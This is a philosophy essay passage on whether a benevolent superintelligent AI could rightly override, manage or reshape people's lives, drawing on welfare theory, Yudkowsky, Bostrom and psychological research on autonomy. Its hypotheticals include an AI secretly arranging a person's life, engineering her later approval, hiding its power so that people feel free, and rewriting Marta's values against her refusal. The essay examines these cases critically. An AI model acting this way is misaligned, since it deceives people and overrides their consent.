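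Xian and Mao propose a negative version of the constraint, which avoids the problem in Samantha's case. Something on the objective list benefits a person unless she would reject it after sincere reflection, with accurate information and no distortion in her thinking. She doesn't have to want or approve of it. Samantha's poem still benefits her because her objection to it is shallow. Xian and Mao admit that many rejections are hard to classify as rational or irrational.

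This seems to be the most defensible version, and it fits the woman who has understood everything the AI can explain and still says no. It doesn't help Ruth, because if there is no God, her reason for refusing a life without Mass rests on a factual mistake and her refusal no longer counts.

### Manufactured approval

The endorsement constraint doesn't protect someone whose life the AI manages in secret, because she can wholeheartedly endorse her job and her marriage without knowing about the AI's role in them. A defender of the constraint could reply that she has to endorse her life as it really is, including the AI's part in it. But then a deceived man's love for his children might also do him no good, because he is wrong about how they came to live nearby.

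A worse problem arises if endorsement is what turns other goods into benefits, because the AI then has a reason to produce endorsement. It might force the woman into a new life and adjust her until she was grateful. *Liberalism and Paternalism*, a critique of Ronald Dworkin, points out that he makes concessions about paternalism that people later endorse, and calls his limits on such endorsement arbitrary. His main limit would rule out approval that the AI won by weakening her ability to think critically about the change.

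That limit isn't obviously arbitrary, since there is an intelligible reason to rule out drugs, hypnosis and terror. But it may be too weak to restrain a superintelligence, which could leave her reasoning intact, or even improve it, and still choose which arguments she heard and whom she met. George Sher suggests that the test may be whether her later approval responds to reasons, and L. W. Sumner thinks that people can come to endorse something genuinely even after indoctrination. If they are right, an AI that forced her into a life that was in fact better could often count on her approval afterwards. The limit would then govern how the AI changed her mind but do little to stop it from acting before she agreed.

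### Maximising autonomy

An AI that valued autonomy above everything else would still interfere with people's choices if it aimed to give each person as much autonomy as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the autonomy of a whole person from autonomy in a particular act or area of life. Overriding one choice can leave someone with less autonomy today but more over her lifetime, so the AI would override it whenever the later gain outweighed the loss.

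It sometimes seems right to interfere with one of a person's choices in order to preserve their later autonomy. Arneson describes Tom, a healthy young man who wants to kill himself over a trivial disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Tom knows he would get over it, but he doesn't care. Stopping him would interfere with one choice but preserve decades of later ones. Most people would stop him, and an AI that cared about his autonomy would have a good reason to do the same.

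But the same reasoning applies to much less drastic decisions. Suppose that at twenty, Ruth had wanted to enter an enclosed convent and take a vow of obedience. She had thought about it for years and knew what it involved. Her life in the convent would contain 5 units of autonomy, compared with 30 outside. If overriding her choice takes away 5 of those 30 units, keeping her out still leaves her with 25. Giving autonomy lexical priority makes the problem worse, because the AI would then keep her out even if she would be far happier inside. It would have similar autonomy-based reasons to stop people from leaving school early or taking up dangerous sports.

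Raz tries to prevent this by limiting paternalism. He allows only measures that are "compatible with respect for autonomy" and that do no more than create the conditions for it. An AI that follows this rule could teach Ruth to read and make sure that she had other options, but it could not bar the convent door, because once she has the abilities and the options, the choice is hers. It could still promote her autonomy, but it would have to respect her choice even when overriding it would leave her with more autonomy.

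Such a limit is hard to derive from the claim that autonomy is good for her. As with the experience machine, others may not impose something on her just because it would be good for her, and Fletcher agrees. An AI that accepted this would let the young Ruth into the convent, even though it could give her a more autonomous life by keeping her out.

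## Achievement and the harm of too much help

An AI could leave all of a person's choices to her and still deprive her of something good by doing too much. Suppose she wants to write a novel, and the AI writes a better one overnight in her style and puts her name on the cover. Nobody has forced her to do anything, but she has not written a novel. Griffin, Rice and Fletcher all include achievement or accomplishment among the things that are good for people, and it may be something that one person cannot give to another.

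### What counts as an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product might be a proof, a garden or standing on a summit. Tying one's shoelaces is not an achievement for most adults because it is easy. Success through luck is not an achievement either, because it does not come from competence. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), a post on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a lottery winner. She bought the ticket, and winning was exceptionally difficult, but she did not win through skill.

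Bradford admits that it is strange for difficulty to make something valuable, since people usually try to avoid it. She explains this with a form of perfectionism, the view that it is good for people to exercise their characteristic human capacities. Doing something hard exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason, even if the product is worth very little. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) explains the value of achievement differently but also concludes that an achievement benefits the achiever whatever its product is worth.

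*Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* (Keller, 2004) starts from goals instead of difficulty. Keller thinks that achieving a goal makes a person's life better in one respect, even if the goal is crazy or self-destructive. He rejects the "Instrumental View", which a hedonist would accept, that achieving a goal benefits you only if the thing you were aiming at would benefit you anyway. On Keller's view, someone who sets out to eat a bowl of gravel would be better off failing, but only because the harm is greater than the benefit of succeeding. It is hard to believe that there is any benefit in achieving that goal, but easier to believe it about spending ten years building a cathedral out of matchsticks.

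Achieving a goal is different from having a desire satisfied. If a woman wants malaria to end, her desire is satisfied no matter who ends it. But if her goal is to play a sonata, a recording doesn't achieve it for her. When someone else competently produces the result, the achievement is theirs.

### Four levels of help

This suggests a limit on how much an AI should help. Past some point, making a task easier or taking over more of it removes some of the difficulty or causal role that made the result the person's own. Her life is then worse in that respect, even if the result is better.

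Suppose Ines has wanted for years to climb a mountain that most climbers fail to summit. The AI can help her in four ways, each going further than the last.

| What the AI does | Chance of reaching the summit if she tries | Chance if she stays at home | Is it her achievement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains her for a year and gives her accurate weather forecasts | 60% | 0% | Yes |
| Also tells her where to put each hand and foot | 85% | 0% | Yes, but a smaller one |
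| Also puts her in a powered suit that does the lifting and corrects every slip | 99% | 0% | No |
| Picks her up from her house and carries her to the summit | 100% | 100% | No |

Training makes a climber more likely to succeed, but the strength and skill are her own by the time she uses them. When an AI chooses every hold for her, she no longer works out the route herself, which is part of climbing. She still achieves something by hauling herself up the mountain, just as clients do when guides lead them up Everest.

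With the suit, reaching the summit is no longer an achievement. It still depends entirely on whether she sets out, but it is now about as hard as taking a lift. On the last level, she also has no causal role. So an achievement requires more than an outcome that depends on one's choices.

How much help is too much varies with a person's abilities. If Ines could not walk, a suit that gave her ordinary strength and left the climbing to her would make the achievement possible. Whether help is excessive depends on how much difficult work it leaves her, not on how advanced it is.

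### Yudkowsky on being helped too much

Yudkowsky discusses the same problem in his essays on "fun theory", his name for the study of what would make a future worth living in. *Free to Optimize* (2009) warns that help can be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect the outcome, or seem so reliable that she stops trying. He mentions children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, some of whom never become strong because they have so little need to do anything. He objects to an AI keeping people motivated by lying about how reliable its help is, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

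Yudkowsky illustrates the loss of control with money. An AI that ensures you end up with at least $1,000,000 predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself, but if the AI had predicted that you would earn nothing, it would have given you the full million. For any predicted earnings *e* up to $1,000,000, its gift is 1,000,000 − *e*, so you always end up with $1,000,000. If another AI gave you a flat million, its gift would be 4,000 times as large, but your total would be 1,000,000 + *e*, so every dollar you earned would be an extra dollar. Yudkowsky suggests that the larger gift interferes less with your life.

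The AI might, though, have chosen the flat million because it wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750. Its actions are the same, but it has again settled the outcome in advance. Yudkowsky accepts that a person can reasonably care about this, and describes the concern as a desire "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent". One reader replied that you need only care about what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less, not about its reasoning. That seems clearer, and it makes the desire look less strange.

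The $250 still takes away less than Yudkowsky implies. The AI guaranteed that you would have a million dollars, but not that you would earn nearly all of it. Similarly, suppose the AI followed Ines out of sight, ready to carry her to the summit if she gave up. She was certain to reach the summit, but not certain to climb there herself, and she did. The hidden guarantee takes away her control over the result but not her achievement, unless the AI also arranged for her to keep trying.

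Yudkowsky proposes a world with improved rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use, and no "meddling gods". The rules would work like gravity, which doesn't adjust itself to individuals, so nobody prays to it to spare an aeroplane. He also compares this to courts that follow precedent so that people can predict the law and plan around it. A reader objected that the improvements we would want may be too complicated to work like gravity, and that something intelligent would have to apply them. The objection is fair, but people can plan around a complicated mechanism if its effects are predictable, as drivers do with airbags, though few know what triggers them.

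*Amputation of Destiny* (2008) applies these ideas to the Culture, the rich interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years, while superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and population centres. When citizens want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out themselves. They play very complicated games, but these have no lasting consequences for anyone's life.

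Yudkowsky objects to the Minds being in the Culture at all, because they take over the role of main character, whereas other critics usually object that the Minds manipulate people. He compares them to the lion Aslan in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch while four children merely accompany him. The Culture justifies its comfortable life by its good works among less advanced societies, but the Minds could do those works faster and better than people can. Yudkowsky doesn't think people can find meaning in "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". He would either keep superintelligences out of human affairs or create people with a different emotional makeup. He does hope that people will gradually grow into superhuman minds themselves.

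People can still achieve things in areas where machines outperform them, such as winning difficult games of chess. On Bradford's account, a machine's ability to do something doesn't make it any easier for a person to do it unaided. But if the value of an achievement depends on how a person compares with competitors, a superintelligence might reduce that value even if it didn't help anyone with the task. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, and said that even becoming number one would no longer put him at the top. His reaction suggests that some people care a good deal about the comparison. Others might not mind, just as runners generally don't mind that cars are faster.

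### Deep Utopia

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a "post-instrumental" condition in which the AI has solved nearly everything and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, in which even self-improvement is pointless because, for example, tiny robots could exercise your body while you sleep and an AI could edit new knowledge into your brain.

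It is not obvious whether editing would give you knowledge. Bradford mentions epistemologists such as John Greco and Ernest Sosa, who think knowledge is an achievement because a person who knows something has reached the truth through her own cognitive ability. On their view, an AI that inserted true beliefs might not give anyone knowledge. Bradford rejects this view as circular, because achieving something already requires knowledge in the form of competence.

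In the interview *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, from The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, because they give shape to lives that might otherwise go soft. He thinks of purpose as something worthwhile that takes sustained effort and draws on a person's abilities. In a solved world, people could nearly always take the shortcut of asking the AI.

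Bostrom is nonetheless optimistic, although he thinks we might have to give up or rethink some values. He offers what The Independent describes as "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experience of things like beauty and truth, activity done for its own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and traditions. Artificial purpose means adopting a goal to have something to strive for, as Everest climbers do. The last ring covers things a machine cannot do for you, such as making a gift by hand for someone you love. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* adds the examples of attending church at Easter and honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

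Feeling fulfilled would not be enough, because an AI could make everyone feel satisfied without giving them lives worth being satisfied with. The writer Calum Chace describes Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired his brain to delight in carving perfect chair legs. Peer is never bored, even after carving hundreds of thousands of them, but his life is profoundly boring.

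Some theories of meaning also require a person to produce value in the world, which she couldn't do if her efforts were entirely redundant. Bostrom replies that she could still love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton mainly objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these sources of value against each other. Without that explanation, Bostrom hasn't shown that beauty would compensate for lost purpose.

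### Automation and games

A milder version of the problem could arise without a superintelligence. Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation creates "achievement gaps" at work. When a machine does the difficult part of a job, the worker may only maintain the machine or follow its instructions, as when software plans each step of a warehouse worker's route. They describe this as the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human is clearly to blame. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply, agrees that automation is worrying in general but argues that the claim about achievement is less so, because it rests on conceptual ambiguities. A gap in one job also doesn't show that people achieve less overall, since someone who no longer spends all day on invoices might use the time to learn the cello.

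In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher argues that people could find much of what they need in games. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Games let people develop skill and virtues such as fairness, and they remain difficult even when no practical task is. This fits Bradford's account well, because if the value of an achievement doesn't depend on its product, it shouldn't matter that a game produces nothing people need.

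Yudkowsky's complaint that games lack lasting consequences is partly convincing, since writing a constitution seems a greater achievement than winning an equally difficult tournament. Astral Codex Ten raises a different problem, that weightlifting would stop being exciting if scientists could calculate exactly how much anyone would lift after a given training programme. But Bradford's conditions for achievement don't require suspense, and a lifter who knows she will succeed if she completes two hard years of training still has to complete them.

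Some people may also want real danger. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the AI's help is unavailable, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse might die. The reviewer asks what should happen if she changes her mind and calls for help. An AI that let her die to keep her climb authentic would care more about the achievement than about her.

### How much achievement can justify

If people can create difficulty whenever they want it, the AI has little reason to preserve hardship. Bostrom remarks that the current world with childhood leukaemia removed "seems just better", although curing it would deprive future researchers of the chance to do so. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or an AI succeeded. If a disease killed 1,000 children a year and the AI withheld a cure for five years so that a scientist could finish discovering it, 5,000 children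 would die in the meantime.

Those deaths are harms to other people, so they don't show what would be best for the scientist. We can set them aside by supposing that she is the only person with the disease. She will die soon if she isn't given the cure, perhaps just after finding it herself, but will live another forty years at +3 if she is. Giving her the cure takes away one great achievement but adds 120 units of wellbeing and time for other achievements, so it would almost certainly be better for her.

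The value of overcoming an obstacle does not make the obstacle good. A man who learns to walk again after an accident has done something admirable, but that gives us no reason to injure people.

Taking achievement seriously can also lead to a new kind of paternalism. An AI that thought struggle was good for people might refuse to help those who asked, or secretly put difficulties in their way. A woman who wants help with her tax return so that she can spend the evening with her children does not need an AI that thinks she should practice her arithmetic instead. Even if the AI were right about what was good for her, that alone would not entitle it to impose a struggle on her, any more than it would entitle it to put her in an experience machine.

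### What the AI should leave undone

The value of achievement gives the AI a reason not to finish what someone is trying to do on her own, and not to arrange successes that she believes she earned. If an overseer in a managed life secretly persuades an employer to hire a woman, she has not won the job herself, though she can still achieve a great deal by doing it well. It would be better for the overseer to teach her the skills or tell her about the vacancy. Achievement would not give the AI a reason to withhold food, safety or medicine, because their main benefits don't depend on the recipient having produced them.

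It would also have a reason against wireheading, since a woman in constant artificial bliss achieves nothing. But achievement alone may well be worth less than the 240 units she would gain. The argument is stronger against an overseer who arranges a modest improvement in her career, because his help benefits her only a little and may take away much of what made the career hers.

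## Psychological evidence on autonomy and wellbeing

Psychologists study whether autonomy is good for people by asking them how free they feel and how their lives are going, and sometimes by giving them more control to see whether they do better. Philosophers usually approach the question by comparing imaginary lives. If the psychological research showed that people cannot flourish without autonomy, an AI that wanted them to flourish would apparently have to let them run their own lives. Prinzing's argument about a loving superintelligence relies on this research.

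### Self-determination theory

Most of the research belongs to self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs. Competence is the ability to affect the world and get results one values. Relatedness means having close relationships in which people care for each other. Autonomy means feeling that one acts willingly and in keeping with who one is. Deci and Ryan compare these needs to the nutrients plants require to grow.

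People can be autonomous in this sense while depending on others. Suppose a woman gives up her flat to look after her father, so she now relies on him for a place to live and plans her days around his medicines. She is acting autonomously if she does this because she loves him, but not if her brothers have shamed her into it. The theory is about perceived autonomy, so someone with little say over her own life can still score well. In the convent, Ruth might have obeyed willingly every day and felt as autonomous as anyone. *Basic psychological need satisfaction and well-being across age*, a survey of Dutch and Belgian adults, found that older people reported more autonomy than younger ones, although old age often makes people more dependent on others.

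People can also come to do willingly what they first did under pressure, a process known in the theory as internalization. A boy who practises the piano because his mother insists may later practise because he loves it. In a review of research on students, Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024) explain that people whose needs are met absorb the value of what they do more deeply, and that this improves their performance and wellbeing.

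Researchers measure the needs with questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "My choices are based on my true interests and values". Newer questionnaires add statements such as "I feel pressured to do many things", because frustrating a need seems to do a different kind of harm from merely failing to satisfy it. An employee who doesn't identify with her job may lack enthusiasm, whereas one whose boss watches and controls her may become stressed or depressed. All these statements are about how a person feels, so the man whose father secretly bribes his employers could sincerely give the best possible answer to each.

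### What surveys have found

*General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) combined 27 studies from the United States and East Asia, with 36 separate samples and 12,906 participants. The average correlation between autonomy and subjective wellbeing, which covers life satisfaction and pleasant and unpleasant emotions, was 0.46. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 65 of every 100 people in the top half for autonomy are also in the top half for wellbeing, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

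That is a substantial link, but many people still feel free yet unhappy, or controlled yet content. Its strength ranged from 0.10 in one American sample to 0.71 in two others. Yu and colleagues estimate that about 89 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

Some psychologists think that autonomy is a value of Western, individualistic societies and contributes less to wellbeing elsewhere. Yu and colleagues found a correlation between autonomy and wellbeing of 0.48 in American samples and 0.43 in East Asian ones. The difference was not statistically significant. They would almost certainly have detected a medium or large difference, but had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a small one. They sensibly treat the result as a lack of evidence for a cultural difference, not as proof that there is none.

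Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, surveyed people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States about their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Satisfaction of each need predicted wellbeing even after controlling for the other two, and frustration of each need predicted ill-being. The pattern held in all four countries, regardless of how strongly people wanted these needs satisfied. That result fits poorly with desire theory, which would lead us to expect autonomy to do more for people who want it more. It could also give an AI a reason to press autonomy on people who would rather be told what to do.

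The largest study used European Social Survey answers from 48,550 people in 27 countries. *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (Martela, Lehmus-Sun et al., 2022) found that satisfaction of the three needs was strongly related to happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, and to fewer symptoms of depression, in every country. Martela (2023) adds that the needs accounted for much, and in many cases all, of the link between socio-economic position and wellbeing. One possible explanation is that money makes people happier largely by making them feel freer, more capable and closer to others. If so, an AI that made everyone rich but constantly gave them orders might do them much less good than it expected.

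In a meta-analysis of research on young people, Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) found that autonomy was related to wellbeing across cultures. After they adjusted for publication status and the reliability of the measures, this link was stronger in collectivistic countries than in individualistic ones. The link between autonomy and ill-being, however, was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe. Culture seems to make a difference, but not in the simple way the critics predicted.

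### Why the surveys are weak evidence of causes

In nearly all this research, the same people report how free they feel and how happy they are, so a good mood may raise both ratings. Happiness may also make people feel free, or a third factor, such as a cheerful temperament, may produce both. Every study Yu and colleagues analyzed relied on self-reports, and the participants' average age was about 23. The analysis is also correlational, and the researchers call for experiments and long-term studies to establish whether autonomy causes wellbeing.

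The questions about autonomy and life satisfaction may also overlap, because saying that you are free to decide how to live and saying that you are satisfied with your life are both judgments about your life as a whole. That might be why autonomy was more closely related to life satisfaction (0.49) than to pleasant emotions (0.39). Yu and colleagues suggest instead that satisfaction has more to do with living well in a broad sense than emotions do.

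Research on how people treat each other has a similar problem. *Leader autonomy support in the workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018) combined 72 studies covering 32,870 employees. Employees who thought that their managers supported their autonomy were much more autonomously motivated, meaning that they worked willingly. But the studies measured what employees thought of their managers, so they could not distinguish managers who listened from those who convincingly pretended to.

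Ryan, Duineveld and DiDomenico (2023) reviewed the theory's meta-analyses and concluded that they strongly support it in workplaces, health care, parenting and education. Ryan is one of the theory's founders, but the review acknowledges gaps and methodological limits. Agreement among several meta-analyses is good evidence for the correlation, but weaker evidence about its cause if the studies they combine share the same weakness.

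### Experiments in nursing homes

Experiments are better at identifying causes. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran a famous one in a Connecticut nursing home and reported it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that residents deteriorated partly because they had almost nothing to decide. At a meeting on one floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and gave them choices and a plant to look after. At a meeting on another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and nurses watered their plants.

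The residents who had more responsibility became more alert and active and had a greater sense of wellbeing. The two groups had 91 residents in total, but the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents.

Rodin and Langer returned eighteen months later and published a follow-up in 1977. On the floor with more responsibility, 7 of 47 residents had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of 44 (30 per cent) on the other. They mistakenly reported a z-score of 3.14, which would make so large a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. A correction published a year later gave 1.73 and called for a more cautious interpretation. In a message to an email list for psychology teachers, the psychologist Christopher Green (2014) put the corrected p-value at about 0.08, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. He also ran a more common test on the same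 deaths, and the result was not significant either.

The podcaster Mike Hall says in *Hotels and houseplants* that other publications have cited the follow-up more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times. His conclusion that there was no true effect on mortality goes too far. Based on the death counts, the odds of dying were about 2.4 times as high on the floor with less responsibility, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.85 to 6.7. The data are therefore consistent with more responsibility having a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

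Hall's other objection is more serious. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. They chose floors with similar residents, but one floor might still have had kinder nurses or more sunlight. With only one floor in each group, a statistical test can't separate the effect of responsibility from that of living on a particular floor. A later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, gave 14 residents more control and compared them with 14 others. The first group gained in perceived competence and self-esteem, but the study was too small to provide strong evidence.

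Another experiment suggests that control may not have been what helped. Richard Schulz (1976) arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. Others had no say but knew when the student was coming. A third group received visits without warning, and a fourth received none. The residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew the timetable both did better than the other two groups. Perhaps they benefited from having something to look forward to. An AI that made all the decisions could provide that just by being predictable.

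In 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported on the residents up to three and a half years after the visits ended. Those who had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. This is weak evidence because each group had only about ten people, but it suggests that losing a source of control or predictability might be worse than never having had it. Langer and Rodin's residents could go on making choices after the researchers left, which might explain why their gains seemed to last.

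If Schulz and Hanusa were right, the effect would matter to an AI considering whether to take over decisions people now make for themselves. The AI would be taking control from adults who had relied on having it all their lives. It would also have a reason not to give people new powers that it intended to take back.

### Choices made by people we trust

The best-known experiment on the other side is by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999). American children aged seven to nine worked on word puzzles. Some chose their own puzzles, some heard that the experimenter had chosen, and some heard that their mothers had. White American children did best and played longest when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children did so when they thought their mothers had chosen. In a second experiment with a computer game, the Asian American children were most motivated when they thought their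 classmates had chosen for them.

This is good evidence that people don't always do best by choosing for themselves. Defenders of self-determination theory reply that it doesn't count against autonomy in their sense, because a child who trusts her mother may adopt the mother's choice as her own. Research that Yu and colleagues cite supports this distinction between autonomy and choosing for oneself. When Stijn Van Petegem and colleagues (2013) separated teenagers' feeling of volition from their independence, only volition predicted wellbeing. Valery Chirkov and colleagues (2003) found that people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States who followed their culture's customs by personal choice reported higher wellbeing than those who followed them because of social pressure.

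This reply could make the theory impossible to refute, because any choice by someone else that turned out well could count as one the person had made her own. Van Petegem's study reduces this risk by measuring volition separately. But the reply also makes the theory less useful as an argument against a benevolent AI choosing for people. If children can feel autonomous while their mothers choose for them, adults might feel autonomous while an AI they trust chooses for them.

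Iyengar and Lepper measured children's motivation and performance on puzzles and games, not how well their lives went, and the children had not objected to their mothers choosing for them. The results suggest that an AI could benefit people by making decisions they are happy to leave to it. They don't support making decisions against someone's will, and most of the research on frustration suggests that people would suffer if an AI did so.

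Waterschoot and Ryan (2026) note that earlier research linked democracy to wellbeing, but with mixed results. The benefits may be weaker in poorer countries, where effective government and basic resources may matter more. A superintelligence might be better than any government at providing both. That would give poor countries a reason to want its help, but people can accept help with running hospitals and still want to choose their own leaders.

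### Would a benevolent AI respect autonomy?

If feeling autonomous makes people better off in every culture, a benevolent AI would have good reason to explain itself and offer people choices, and not to order them about. But that wouldn't necessarily give it a reason to let them run their own lives.

People can feel autonomous without being autonomous. In research published in 1972, David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of loud noise. They gave some of them a button that would stop it, but asked them not to use it unless they had to. Hardly anyone pressed the button, yet those who had one did better afterwards on puzzles and proofreading. A disconnected button would presumably have helped just as much, as long as nobody tried it. An AI that hid its power over people's lives could similarly make them feel in control, on a much larger scale. Nozick's experience machine could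 satisfy all three needs, as the questionnaires measure them, by making someone in a tank feel free, capable and loved.

A defender of the theory could answer that such deceptions rarely last. Employees find out when a manager is only pretending to listen, so the reliable way to make people feel autonomous is to give them real choices. That is probably good advice for human managers, but a superintelligence could be much harder to catch.

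Deci and Ryan define autonomy partly as acting in a way that fits the self, so feeling free is not enough. This rules out crude tricks like hypnosis, under which someone might feel free while doing things that don't fit her at all. But someone else can arrange a life that fits a woman's values, and an AI that understood her well might do it better than she could. Raz's condition of independence, that others must not manipulate her, is a separate requirement, and the questionnaires don't test it.

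A second gap concerns whether the needs cause wellbeing or are part of it. Yu and colleagues treat them as predictors of wellbeing. Martela and Ryan (2023) argue that they should form a core part of one dimension of wellbeing, and that governments should include them when measuring citizens' wellbeing.

If perceived autonomy is only a cause of wellbeing, other causes may be able to make up for its loss. If the whole correlation of 0.46 is causal, lowering a woman's perceived autonomy by one standard deviation, from the average to about the bottom sixth, would lower her wellbeing by 0.46 standard deviations. An AI that could raise her wellbeing by a full standard deviation some other way would leave her better off. This is compatible with the finding by Chen and colleagues that each need makes its own contribution, because separate contributions can still add up. If one unit of each need adds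 0.3 to wellbeing, losing one unit of autonomy while gaining one unit each of competence and relatedness would raise her wellbeing by 0.3. Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec (2006) found that balance among the needs matters as well as the total, which would reduce her gain but might not cancel it.

Correlations can't establish that autonomy is part of wellbeing. That is a philosophical question, and Hooker's comparison of two lives addresses it more directly than any survey can. Even if Martela and Ryan are right, they would be adding the satisfaction of a psychological need to wellbeing. An AI that accepted their view would still have a reason to make people feel free, whether or not they were.

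The evidence is also about human beings as they are now. Self-determination theory holds that the needs it identifies are part of human nature. But a plant breeder can try to produce a tomato that needs less water, and a superintelligence might similarly be able to change people so that they flourished under constant instruction. Existing studies could not show that the changed people were missing anything, because the people studied had a different psychology. Anyone who still objected would have to argue that changing people in this way wronged them, or that governing one's own life is good for people whatever their psychology.

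The evidence gives people much more protection if the AI may not deceive them or alter their minds. It could then make them feel autonomous only by giving them real choices, or by making decisions openly and earning enough trust that they were glad to leave those decisions to it. Overriding someone who wasn't glad to do so would frustrate one of their basic needs. The evidence supports counting that as a harm, but the ban on deceiving people or altering their minds needs a separate justification.

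## Whether changing a person's desires or identity benefits that person

An AI could change what people care about instead of deceiving them. Suppose Marta is an ambitious sculptor who is devoted to her work and often dissatisfied. A superintelligence offers to turn her into a placid woman who loves gardening and has no interest in art. She refuses, but it makes the change overnight anyway. She wakes up delighted. A year later, knowing exactly what happened, she thanks it.

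Marta the sculptor would have said that the AI destroyed what mattered most to her, but Marta the gardener says that it rescued her. Neither is wrong about the facts, so it is unclear whether the AI benefited anyone, and by whose standard. A single implanted craving, like that of Parfit's addict, can conflict with the rest of a person's outlook. The AI changed Marta's whole outlook, so she no longer has values that would lead her to object. Nozick's transformation machine would also change its users' whole outlook, but they choose their new selves.

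### Choosing a change one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) opens with Dracula offering you one chance to become a vampire. The vampires you consult think the choice is easy. But you can't find out what their life is like without joining them, and if you do join, you will judge it by a vampire's tastes instead of your current ones.

Paul distinguishes two kinds of transformative experience. An experience is epistemically transformative if it gives a person knowledge that she could get in no other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's example of the durian, a fruit that some people say smells like dead rats. Hearing this doesn't tell you how it tastes or whether you will like it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or what it is like to be her. Becoming a parent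 may do both. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, explain that both kinds make rational choice difficult. When an experience is epistemically transformative, people can't predict on good evidence how valuable it will be to them. When it is personally transformative, it is unclear whether they should decide only by their current preferences or also by their later ones.

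A superintelligence could largely remove the first difficulty. It could predict that the gardener would rate her life 9 out of 10 and tell Marta. Marta still wouldn't know what that life feels like, but people make sensible choices on the word of a friend who knows their tastes, and the AI would be far more reliable than a friend. The prediction doesn't help with the second difficulty, because Marta would learn what the gardener will value but not whether she herself should care.

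Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of revelation, to discover what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this leaves out a person's moral reasons and her practical identity, roughly the commitments by which she understands who she is. Revelation also doesn't help the AI with Marta. Curiosity about a new life gives someone a reason to try it, but Marta isn't curious about this one.

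### Being glad afterwards

The AI could point to her gratitude. People often reason this way about their own choices, as when someone goes for a run because she will be glad she did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when such reasoning is good. She imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl should wait, even though if she has the baby she will love the child and reasonably not wish that she had waited.

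The girl's reasoning would work if a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires were true. The principle is, roughly, that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth doesn't change. Harman argues that preferences are different because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love and who you have become, and both change. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child, and the girl doesn't love that child yet.

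How strongly a person would be glad of a change is also a poor guide to whether it benefits them. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be gladder to have had the fifth child than she would ever be to have prudently stopped at four, because people feel love more strongly than they feel satisfaction at having been prudent.

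Harman still thinks that future gladness is usually good evidence that a choice is right, but not if, for example, the gladness rests on misleading information or arises because the person can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. The second exception applies to Marta. As a gardener, she is glad partly because the sculptor's life no longer seems like one she could have wanted. Her gratitude may be reasonable and still be weak evidence that the AI benefited the sculptor.

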